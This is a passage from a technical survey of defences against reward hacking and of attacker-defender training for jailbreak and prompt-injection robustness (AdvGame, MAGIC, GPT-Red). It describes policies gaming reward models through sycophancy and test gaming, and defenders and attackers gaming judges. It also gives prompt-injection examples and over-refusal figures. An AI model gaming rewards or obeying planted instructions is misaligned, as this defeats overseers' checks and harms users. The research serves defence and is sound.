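| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
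| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's finds | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The table also shows that Adv-RM did better than ensembles on every measure, but its lead on sycophancy was only 2.2 percentage points.

The Auditor reduced hacking the most, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The method in the row above used what the same Hacker found to retrain the reward model, so most of the difference between the two methods probably comes from checking each response during training. Even with the Auditor, the policy gamed its tests almost five times as often as the original model.

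The Auditor's accuracy is less clear. Beigi and colleagues report a 79% to 84% chance that it ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit of the kind it trained on. They also report that it misclassifies 4% to 9% of each type of response. Error rates that low would imply a ranking chance of at least 85% in every domain, so the two tests presumably used different responses.

#### What transfers between domains

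Hacking spread to behaviour that the Hacker was not rewarded for. Training a Hacker only on test gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training one only on sycophancy raised its test gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

The ability to detect gaming transferred unevenly from one kind to another. Auditors trained on sycophancy or on length detected the other with a ranking accuracy of 75% to 77%, where chance is 50%. When one of the two kinds was code, accuracy was only 55% to 62%. Policy training showed a similar pattern. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut summaries from 347 to 178 tokens but reduced test gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

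Learning to game tests can make a policy more sycophantic, so an Auditor trained only on code may miss much of the damage. A single Auditor trained on all three kinds of exploit performed similarly to the specialised Auditors, but developers had to know which three kinds to include.

### Training scorers on altered text

Tamber and colleagues repair scoring models without a learned adversary. They alter each response with typos, swapped words or an unrelated sentence, and add a penalty

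max(0, r(altered) − r(original))²

whenever the alteration raises the score. Some word swaps use the model's gradients to find the most harmful replacement. A further technique disturbs the numbers that represent the words inside the model.

Training against one kind of alteration often gave little protection against another. For a reward model with 3 billion parameters, gradient-guided training reduced the success of gradient-guided attacks from 95% to 68% of rejected responses, but attacks that swapped in plausible words from another language model still succeeded on 97%. Combining training methods was usually the most robust approach, but even then plausible-word attacks succeeded on 97%. These attacks could make up to 512 edits. Tamber and colleagues show that allowing fewer edits makes a repaired model look safer than it is.

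Larger reward models weren't reliably more robust either. In one family of strong models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, inserting an unrelated sentence raised the score more often in the larger models.

Their most surprising result was that a reward model that was worse at predicting preferences produced better policies. At high strength, the combined method gave the reward model a higher loss on held-out preferences than a model without adversarial training, and lower accuracy on benchmarks than the medium-strength version. Yet another language model preferred the policy trained with the high-strength reward model in 46.5% of comparisons, against 42.5% for the one trained with the ordinary reward model. With a stronger penalty on drift, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. The rest were ties, and medium and high strength did not differ significantly.

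These gains are modest and depend on a single judge model, but they are consistent with the gold-model experiments. Static tests measure how well a reward model compares responses like those in its training data, whereas optimisation pushes a policy towards the responses the reward model scores most wrongly. Removing a few large errors therefore matters more than a small loss of accuracy on familiar comparisons.

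### IR³: a penalty or a budget for hacking

Some repairs begin after a policy has already learned to hack. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, first reconstruct what the policy learned to value by training a new reward network to distinguish its responses from those of the original model. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features, then splits the reconstructed reward into many separate contributions. On a set of known hacked responses, the program flags features that add much more reward than they usually do. The reward thus has two parts,

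r = r_clean + r_hack.

The penalty variant retrains the policy on r_clean − η·r_hack, where η is a fixed weight that the designers choose. The constraint variant maximises r_clean while keeping the average of r_hack below a limit ε, typically 10% to 20% of its original level, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to set the weight on r_hack.

| | Before repair | Best other method | Penalty variant | Constraint variant |
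|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 3.52 | 3.95 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Gap between training score and gold score | 1.86 | 1.08 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Harmless requests refused | 23.4% | 14.5% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| Harmful requests refused | 89.8% | 90.5% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

The multiplier performed about as well as a well-chosen penalty, but no better. It removed the need to search for η and let the designers state how much hacking they would accept. Like the constraint on collisions, its limit applies to an average, so it would allow a few badly hacked responses if most others were clean.

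Both variants depend on 100 to 500 examples of the hacking to be removed. *HARVE* (2026) describes a repair that has the same requirement but takes less compute, because it involves no further training. The method compares the activations for hacked and good responses, finds the directions that separate them, and removes those directions from the final calculation of the score.

### How far a repair reaches

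All these repairs train the critic on exploits that have already been found, and some evidence suggests that they protect it only against similar ones. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the behaviours discovered during policy training, and the next policy still learned to hack it. The attacks that Tamber and colleagues tested often got past defences built for other attacks. Adv-RM's attack stops working after two rounds, but this shows only that one search method can no longer find mistakes, and a different search might still succeed.

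A policy trained against a detector may also learn to avoid detection without giving up the behaviour.

Other results show that repairs can generalise further. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a fixed penalty for detected hacking during training reduced hacking on two other sets of programming problems, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. The method needs some information about the true reward or about whether a response was hacked, which is easier to get for code than for counselling. The transfer between sycophancy and length in Adversarial Reward Auditing shows that two exploits can look different to a reader but produce similar patterns in the reward model.

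Adv-RM gives perhaps the strongest evidence that repairing a reward model can help against exploits that nobody listed. Its adversary wrote gibberish and text without punctuation, whereas policies that trained too long on an ordinary reward model mostly developed milder habits, such as too much formatting. Removing the crude exploits still delayed the decline in quality. However, a repair's success on the listed exploits doesn't show how far it helps against others.

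### Repeated rounds

Baldo and colleagues keep searching for new exploits while the policy trains. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses, along with their scores, and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A judge model then checks every response against the whole list and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each penalty that applies. A penalty stays on the list until none of the sampled responses triggers it.

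With this method, the counselling benchmark peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, compared with 3.69 and 3.37 for the reward model alone. The writing benchmark peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. The penalties therefore delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it. The habit of starting with "Okay" spread just as before until a penalty specifically for it was added.

The search also catches common habits, such as a repetitive opening, more easily than rare violations, such as dangerous instructions. It accepts a new penalty only if the behaviour appears in responses to at least two of the 16 prompts it samples. If a violation occurs independently in 1 response out of 1,000, the chance of reaching that threshold in any of the 40 checks during a full run is about 2%.

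### Signals kept out of training

Developers can also keep some measurements out of the policy's reward. The outside benchmarks in the counselling and writing experiments revealed the decline because the policy was not rewarded for raising them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses simple probes on a coding agent's activations to detect hacking while the agent is in use. One of its methods changes the activations only when the hacking signal passes a threshold, which limits side effects on the agent's other abilities.

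A separate probe or benchmark stays useful only while it has little influence on training. If developers train many versions of a policy and always release the one that scores best on it, they select for policies that it overrates. This selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure from thousands of gradient steps, but it grows with the number of versions compared.

### Limits on drift

A limit on the divergence from the original model leaves the policy less room to reach the reward model's mistakes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how large the limit should be for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons in the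 data and a divergence of at most K, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term in the minimum reflects how far the policy may move, and the second reflects how much it can learn from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy can do no better than choose the best of those, and the best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 ln n) above average.

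For example, if p is 1% and M is 100,000, the second term is 7.6, so a divergence above 7.6 can't raise the maximum gain. Ten times as much data raises the term to 9.9 and the maximum gain by only 14%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Because real responses resemble one another, the exact threshold matters less than how slowly it grows with more data.

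Limiting drift also limits how far the policy can move towards better answers. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the drift penalty reduced sycophancy by about 14 points but lowered helpfulness by 9.

The divergence limit is also a weak safeguard against rare violations. Suppose the original model gives a dangerous response to a certain prompt once in 100,000 attempts, and training makes this a thousand times more likely, or once in 100. If nothing else changes, the divergence for that prompt is only about 0.06, far below a limit of 7.6.

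## Attacker and defender language models trained against each other

A language model that gives a dangerous response once in 100,000 ordinary attempts may give it almost every time when somebody finds the right wording, known as a jailbreak. Developers can train the model to withstand known jailbreaks, but people keep inventing new ones. Developers can also train an attacker model alongside the defender, so that the attacker has to find new jailbreaks whenever the defender learns to resist the old ones.

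### One round of training

Each round of AdvGame, a method by Paulus and colleagues, begins with a seed, a plainly worded request labelled harmful or harmless. A harmless seed might ask how to kill a process on a Linux computer, which only sounds violent. The attacker sees the seed and its label and writes two new versions. It tries to make a harmful request look legitimate, for instance by presenting it as part of a research project, and a harmless one look suspicious so that the defender refuses it.

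A judge model then checks whether each version keeps the meaning of the seed. The defender writes two replies to every version that passes. It sees only the rewritten text, so it has to work out whether the request is harmful. The judge then picks the more helpful reply if the seed is harmless, or the better deflection if it is harmful. A deflection engages with the person and offers safe, related information without doing what the request asks.

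The judge also compares the attacker's two versions using the better reply to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. The winner is the version that drew the more compliant reply if the seed is harmful, or the more evasive reply if it is harmless. If neither version kept the seed's meaning, the program skips the comparison.

Both models then take a gradient step that makes the winning texts more likely and the losing ones less likely. If y_w and y_l are the defender's winning and losing replies to a prompt x, its loss is

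−log σ( β · [ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] ),

where π_ref is the original model and σ is the same function as in reward models. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser, measured against the original model. The attacker's loss has the same form. This technique, direct preference optimisation, needs to know only which text won.

### Why the rewards are not opposites

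Self-RedTeam, the earlier method from *Chasing Moving Targets*, uses a single model that alternates between attacker and defender, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. Wen and colleagues argue that training the same parameters on opposing objectives produces conflicting gradients. Paulus and colleagues add that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and that a shared model may end up refusing to write attacks at all.

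AdvGame therefore trains two separate models with two coupled objectives. Let c be the label, s the seed, x the rewritten prompt and y the reply. The attacker ρ maximises the average of

R_att(c, s, x, y) − β · log(ρ(x|c, s)/ρ_ref(x|c, s)),

and the defender π maximises the average of

R_def(c, s, x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

In both averages, x comes from the attacker and y from the defender, so each model's best behaviour depends on the other's. The logarithms penalise drift from the original models, which also keeps the attacks readable.

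If the game were zero-sum, with R_att = −R_def, the attacker could win by provoking gibberish. This is because the judge is instructed to rate replies to a harmful request from 0 to 10 for how well they deflect it, and an unreadable reply scores 0 to 2, the same as a full answer. A flat refusal scores 3 to 5 and a constructive redirection 8 to 10.

AdvGame instead gives the attacker the defender's two goals, but with harmful and harmless requests swapped.

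| | Harmful seed | Harmless seed |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's goal | Deflect | Comply |
| Attacker's goal | Make the defender comply | Make the defender deflect |

To win, the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

Paulus and colleagues show that this game has a unique equilibrium if each model's probabilities can be set freely in every case. But in that equilibrium, the defender's replies depend on the seed and its label, which the real defender isn't given. If a harmful and a harmless seed can both lead to the same text, no single way of replying is best for both. The check on meaning should make such overlaps rarer, but some real requests are ambiguous too.

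### Results and costs

The table shows tests of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. HarmBench here consists of harmful requests with jailbreaks that other methods had computed in advance. WildJailbreak contains both harmful and harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, and DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a collection of jailbreaks from the internet. XSTest's harmless requests contain alarming words. PAIR and GCG attack the tested model directly. PAIR uses another language model to refine readable prompts, while GCG uses the tested model's gradients to find strings that often look like nonsense. Attack success is the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked.

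| Test | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN, attack success | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR, attack success | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
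| GCG, attack success | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 88.0% |

For Qwen, the improvement is large and the drawbacks are small. AdvGame also raised Qwen's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general usefulness, from 55.5 to 61.3, while Self-RedTeam lowered it to 52.2.

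The Llama defender also resisted most attacks, but it refused almost a third of the harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks. It answered XSTest's alarming but plainly worded requests more often than before. It had apparently learned to refuse jailbreak-style prompts whether or not the request was harmful, although 42.0% of the DAN attacks still worked.

GCG, which uses gradients to find attack strings, succeeded about a quarter of the time against each of the two AdvGame defenders. On Qwen, it did slightly better against AdvGame than against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's attacker writes readable language, so its defender isn't trained on strings like GCG's. Paulus and colleagues deliberately excluded such attacks and point to filters that catch improbable text. AdvGame training still gave some protection against GCG, which had succeeded 61.6% of the time against the original Qwen model.

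A comparison of AdvGame with three other defences shows that a low attack success rate can mislead. LifelongSA let through only 0.1% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests, but it answered just 11.2% of the harmless ones and scored 4.4 on Arena-Hard, against 41.0 for AdvGame. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations rather than its prompts, was more competitive. It came close to AdvGame on WildJailbreak, with 5.8% attack success and 68.0% of harmless requests answered, and it stopped every DAN attack. But it answered fewer XSTest requests than AdvGame, at 62.0%, and scored 20.7 on Arena-Hard. The three other defences used the slightly older Llama 3-8B.

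### Which parts of the method matter

Paulus and colleagues changed one part of AdvGame at a time on Qwen. The last three columns show attack success.

| Version | Arena-Hard score | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.3 | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 61.8 | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 56.3 | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
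| No averaging of weights | 60.6 | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker mattered least. The fixed attacker had learned only to produce its output in the right format. The defender trained with it did almost as well on HarmBench, but about twice as many WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against that defender.

A judge that scored replies separately produced better training curves for both players but a clearly worse defender. The curves aren't directly comparable because each run's rewards came from its own judge. A rising curve can mean that the models are learning to score well with a lenient judge. Paulus and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced their 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, which also gave higher rewards.

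During training, AdvGame generates its prompts and replies with copies of the models whose weights are moving averages over recent updates. This averaging had the largest effect, although it has little to do with the game itself. Without it, the defender did worse than Self-RedTeam's on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. But the benefit depends on the learning algorithm. When Paulus and colleagues built a version with numerical rewards and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, averaging raised WildJailbreak attack success from 22.3% to 55.6%.

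The GRPO version of AdvGame also comes closest to a direct comparison with Self-RedTeam, because it differs mainly in using two separate models and rewards that are not exact opposites. It reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 41.1% to 22.3%, but only from 16.8% to 14.9% on HarmBench. Much of AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam therefore seems to come from the preference learning and the pairwise judge.

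### Making the attacker strong enough

GRPO has the model write a group of texts for the same input and gives each text an advantage of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely. If every text in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. This is a problem at the start of training, when a weak attacker fails every time and the defender's replies all score equally well.

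Many models refuse to act as attackers. Llama 3.1-8B tends to refuse to rewrite harmful requests, so Paulus and colleagues used a copy with its refusals removed. Removing refusals is not enough to make a strong attacker, however. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with their safety training removed as attackers against GPT-4.1, and these models succeeded on between 11% and 55% of requests. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained specifically as an attacker succeeded on about 79% with one message and about 90% with up to five.

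The AdvGRPO method prepares the attacker before the defender begins to train. The two models then take turns, each updating for ten steps while the other stays fixed. The attacker has separate rewards for how harmful the defender's reply is and for how well its own prompt keeps to the request and the chosen strategy. AdvGRPO converts each reward into an advantage separately before adding them, so that a reward with a narrow range still counts. Suppose one attack scores 0.2 for harm and 0.9 for prompt quality, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. Adding the raw scores favours the second attack, 1.4 to 1.1. Converting them separately turns the harm scores into −1 and +1 and the quality scores into +1 and −1, so with equal weights the attacks tie.

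Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their ablation with three random seeds. With the full method, attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Without the attacker's early training, it averaged 32.1%, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. The early training probably helps, but three runs are too few to tell by how much. The AdvGame ablation gives only one result for each version, so the 8-point benefit on WildJailbreak from training its attacker is also uncertain.

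MAGIC, by Wen and colleagues, first trains its attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies that include written reasoning. The attacker and defender then take turns, as in AdvGRPO. The attacker learned to combine strategies, such as putting a request into a role-play and translating it into French. On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 70.1% to 19.8% and on HarmBench from 36.3% to 5.5%.

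The three methods cannot be ranked from these papers because they were not all put through the same tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their AdvGame figures from Paulus and colleagues, but the two groups got different results even for the original Qwen model. Attacks on it succeeded 18.8% of the time on HarmBench and 85.9% on WildJailbreak in Bullwinkel's tests, compared with 31.6% and 69.6% in Paulus's. On XSTest, neither method much reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered. The AdvGRPO defender answered 95.6%, the same as the original model in Bullwinkel's tests, and the AdvGame defender answered 81.2%, compared with 82.4% for the original model in Paulus's. Most of the gap between the two defenders was therefore already present in the original model's scores.

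### Over-refusal and difficult harmless requests

MAGIC's ablations complicate the case for training the attacker. The table again concerns Qwen2.5-7B.

| Defender's training | WildJailbreak: attack success | WildJailbreak: harmless answered | XSTest: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Prepared attacker, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
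| Attacker without preparation | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full method let through the most attacks of the four trained versions, but its adapting attacker improved the defender's treatment of harmless requests and preserved its general usefulness. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, the defender trained against the frozen attacker dropped from 33.7% to 23.5%, while the one trained with the full method stayed at 33.2%. Paulus and colleagues found that training the attacker made the defender safer, but they don't report how many harmless requests each version answered in their ablation, so the two findings may not conflict.

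Paulus and colleagues attribute their Llama defender's over-refusal to its attacker. They think the attacker rarely managed the difficult task of disguising a harmless request so well that a model would refuse it. The defender was therefore trained on many disguised harmful requests but few difficult harmless ones, so refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak was a good strategy. They suggest adding harmless requests in jailbreak form to the training data, having left such requests out to study the attacker-defender game on its own.

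MAGIC's preparation similarly included 20,000 harmless requests that another model had rewritten adversarially, and its Llama defender still answered 96.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. In AdvGRPO, by contrast, the attacker disguises only harmful requests, and the defender receives harmless ones in their plain form. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the share of harmless requests answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%. A stronger attacker seems to make over-refusal worse unless the harmless examples also become harder.

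This explanation is plausible but unproven. Paulus and colleagues support it by noting that their Self-RedTeam version of Llama answered only 72.8% of the harmless requests. Wen and colleagues, however, give a figure of 93.6%, taken from the original Self-RedTeam paper. Details of the training run or the test may therefore matter as much as the attacker's skill.

### How each player games the judge

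The defender can earn reward by replying in a way that the judge misreads. AdvGRPO sets the defender's reward to 0 if the request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the reply are non-Latin. Without this rule, the defender could avoid a bad score for harmful content by switching to another script.

An attacker can earn reward for harm that the defender didn't cause. In conversations of several messages, AdvGRPO's attacker often began answering the harmful request itself instead of trying to get the defender to answer it. The program now gives no reward for prompt quality if the prompt contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, which are typical of answers. Such a simple rule leaves little room for dispute, but it also denies that reward to legitimate attacks that use a numbered list.

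MAGIC's reward may be exploitable in a different way. The defender gains r_harm if a guard model, trained to recognise unsafe text, rates its reply as safe, and loses r_harm if not. It also gains r_ref for refusing when the seed is harmful or answering when the seed is harmless, and loses r_ref otherwise. The attacker receives the negative of this total, plus a reward for correct formatting. Suppose the seed is harmful and the guard model rates gibberish as safe. The attacker then receives r_ref − r_harm for provoking gibberish and r_ref + r_harm for provoking a dangerous answer. The reward is therefore larger for a real violation even though the game is zero-sum, which partly answers the objection to zero-sum rewards.

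But none of these rewards depends on whether the attacker kept the seed's meaning. If the attacker turns a harmful request into a harmless one and the defender answers it, the defender still loses r_ref, because the label comes from the seed. Training on many such cases would teach the defender to refuse harmless requests. The full method's low over-refusal suggests that this didn't happen often, but AdvGame's explicit check is safer.

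The choice of judge also affects how successful a trained defender appears. Wen and colleagues used the same guard model for training and for most of their tests. On HarmBench's plain requests, MAGIC reduced harmful replies from 25.0% to 1.9% when the guard model was the judge, but only from 25.6% to 13.4% in a separate test judged by GPT-4o. Self-RedTeam, which did not train with that guard model, shows a similar gap, with 4.7% in the first test and 19.4% in the second, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that MAGIC's defender learned to fool the guard model. The cautious partial answers that safety training tends to produce are probably scored differently by the two judges or under the two test set-ups.

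### GPT-Red and prompt injection

OpenAI has used the same approach on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker trained with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They know of no larger published training run for safety.

Its main target is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads during a task. For example, an assistant that summarises emails might find a message telling it to forward the user's passwords. OpenAI wants its models to rank instructions by source, with system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages. Text from tools or web pages has no authority. The constraint is that a lower-level instruction must never override a higher-level one.

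In each round, the program picks a task, one of several defenders, a place to insert the attack (such as one search result) and a goal for the attack (such as sending out a secret key). The attacker can use a tool to test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The program discards the drafts, inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue from that point. It then computes the rewards and updates both models.

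The tool makes the search more efficient. In an experiment with a frozen attacker, improving one attack step by step succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when that number was large. The trained attacker can also write programs that test dozens of variants at once. In one case it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

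#### Which attacks count

An attack is useful for training only if a real attacker could carry it out. GPT-Red is allowed to change a single tool result or a few unprotected files, but not, for example, the user's own instruction file. Programs and language models check each attack for forbidden changes and sometimes check its length and format. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0, however much damage it would have done.

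The defender has to resist the attack and also finish its original task. A defender that ignored everything it read would be immune to injections but would earn no reward for the task. Requiring both discourages useless caution more directly than rewarding resistance alone.

GPT-Red also practises jailbreaks, and its reward for these depends on how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a translation or similar change, because the reply would give the user no new information. They also reject attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

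Some exploits got past such checks. In one group of tasks, the attacker tried to make the defender break any rule in a higher-level message, and a grading program decided whether it had succeeded. One message banned symbols and pictograms, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, although few people would say the defender had disobeyed. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this.

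Another message required valid output in JSON, a data format with strict rules about brackets. The attacker asked for 50 levels of nesting so that the defender would lose count. The resulting error is real, but it comes from poor counting rather than from putting the attacker's instructions above the developer's. The attacker wins in much the same way as a zero-sum attacker that provokes gibberish.

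#### Keeping the attacks varied

Early versions of the attacker often used only one narrow class of attacks when trained against a single defender. Training against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, made the attacker look for the weaknesses of the particular defender it was attacking. When an early version trained against nine frozen defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others.

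In AdvGRPO, which used a single defender, the attacker also settled on a few ways of framing a request. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this is why their defender did poorly on the more varied DAN prompts. They tried two techniques that encourage randomness in word choice. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. Because a prompt can use different words and still rely on the same trick, they suggest rewarding new strategies or training against a pool of defenders, which OpenAI's experience supports.

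Wallace and colleagues also compared training against an adapting attacker with training against two frozen ones, one with the testing tool and one without. They used a smaller model from the GPT-5 series as the defender and measured its resistance to held-out attacks. The defender improved fastest and ended up most resistant when it trained against the adapting attacker. During training, that attacker moved from simple attempts to cancel earlier instructions to more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning. The attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose again when the attacker found a new one.

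Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every saved version of the defender, so they had not forgotten how to beat older versions. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender. These comparisons don't measure a finished defender's exploitability, which is how well a new attacker trained only to beat it would do.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists

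OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, and had used GPT-Red's predecessors in the same way since GPT-5.2. The largest reported gain was against a class of difficult attacks in which planted text imitates the model's reasoning. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had learned to rank instructions but had not trained on attacks from this programme.

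Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and tasks kept out of its training. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area, and the whole area of coding agents. Resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% across these sets. Separately, GPT-Red, with access to the testing tool, attacked several models in scenarios from a 2025 public competition. On average, fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded.

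These results are impressive, but OpenAI tested its own models, mostly with attacks from GPT-Red or related attackers. The held-out exercise used new scenarios but the same attacker that supplied the training data. One of the six tests of direct attacks by users consists of prompts that exploit ambiguous rules or graders, so a high score on it is hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also differ in much more than exposure to GPT-Red, and Wallace and colleagues don't report a version of GPT-5.6 trained without it. The controlled experiment with the smaller model is better evidence that the method itself works.

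The attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition are a more independent test. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, though one was initially graded as a success by mistake. But these attacks are fixed texts written before GPT-5.6 existed, whereas a person attacking it today could adapt to its replies. GPT-Red found more working attacks than the competitors had in the same scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

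The effect on ordinary users is harder to assess, because Wallace and colleagues list over-refusal among the things their tests measure but give no figure for it. Rewarding the defender for finishing its task should help, although a model could still reject too many legitimate instructions in an email or a file. The training also addresses only what an attacker tries to make an agent do, not actions outside the agent's authorised scope that nobody requested.

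Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks that unfold over several messages. Multi-message attacks were also a weak point for MAGIC. In a test where an attacker could try ten strategies over several messages, at least one strategy worked for 94.9% of harmful requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B, and for 85.4% after MAGIC's training.

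## When a policy learns its opponent instead of the constraint

A policy that resists its training opponent may have learned only how to handle that opponent. Game theory has terms for the difference, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to define them.

A best response is a strategy that scores as much as possible against a given opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to an opponent who always plays rock is to play paper every time, and a policy trained against this opponent learns to do that. It then wins every game against its training opponent but loses every game to a new opponent who always plays scissors.

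An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Here, both players choose each move a third of the time and average 0. The exploitability of a policy is the amount that a best response gains against it, compared with play at equilibrium. If a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent scores

r − s with paper, p − r with scissors, and s − p with rock.

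The exploitability is the largest of these three numbers. It is 1 for a policy that always plays paper, 0.1 for one that plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, and 0 for one that plays all three moves equally often.

None of this can be seen in the training score. Against an opponent who always plays rock, always playing paper scores 1 and playing each move equally often at random scores 0 on average, so training selects the most exploitable policy over the safest one.

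Letting the opponent adapt doesn't necessarily help. Once the policy plays paper, the opponent learns scissors, so the policy learns rock, the opponent learns paper, the policy learns scissors, and the opponent returns to rock. Every policy in this cycle beats the opponent it has just trained against but has an exploitability of 1. The cycle can repeat forever because the game is non-transitive: A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. The oscillating Lagrange multiplier was a similar case, with a penalty weight as the opponent.

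Fictitious play, a method from 1951, has each player respond to the whole history of the other's moves instead of the latest one. Suppose a learner responds to its own history, starts with rock and switches whenever two moves are equally good. Its first six moves are rock once, paper twice and scissors three times. The best opponent gains 1/6 of a point per game against the mixture of those six moves, compared with a full point against any one of them. The mixture keeps approaching the equilibrium, but the learner still plays a single predictable move on each turn.

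### Beating a one-step attack

The cleanest case of a model exploiting a weak adversary comes from image classification. The adversary may change each colour value in an image by at most ε and tries to make a neural network mislabel it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

A single-step attack moves every colour value in the direction that raises the network's error fastest, as measured at the original image. A multi-step attack takes smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one, which takes longer but finds images that raise the error more.

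Training on one-step attacks takes much less computation, and Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast Is Better than Free* that it can work if the attack starts from a random point within the limit. They used small photographs in ten classes and allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. After training with a step size of 10, with changes cut back to the limit where necessary, the network correctly labelled about 46% of test images under a multi-step attack. Training on a seven-step attack gave about the same result.

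With a step size of 16, the figure was 0%, although the network still labelled about 86% of undisturbed images correctly. Wong, Rice and Kolter call this catastrophic overfitting. During training, the network abruptly loses all resistance to the multi-step attack while still resisting the one-step attack.

The network has learned to make the one-step attack fail. Suppose its error on an image is low with no change, high after a change of 4 and low again after a change of 8. An attack that jumps straight to 8 misses the high error at 4, while one that moves 2 at a time reaches it. The training loss is low for both this network and a robust one, because it measures only the error at 8.

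As a safeguard, Wong, Rice and Kolter periodically run a multi-step attack on a few training images and stop training when accuracy against it collapses. This takes little compute because they use the stronger attack only to test the network, not to generate all its training examples.

### Opponents that win by lying down

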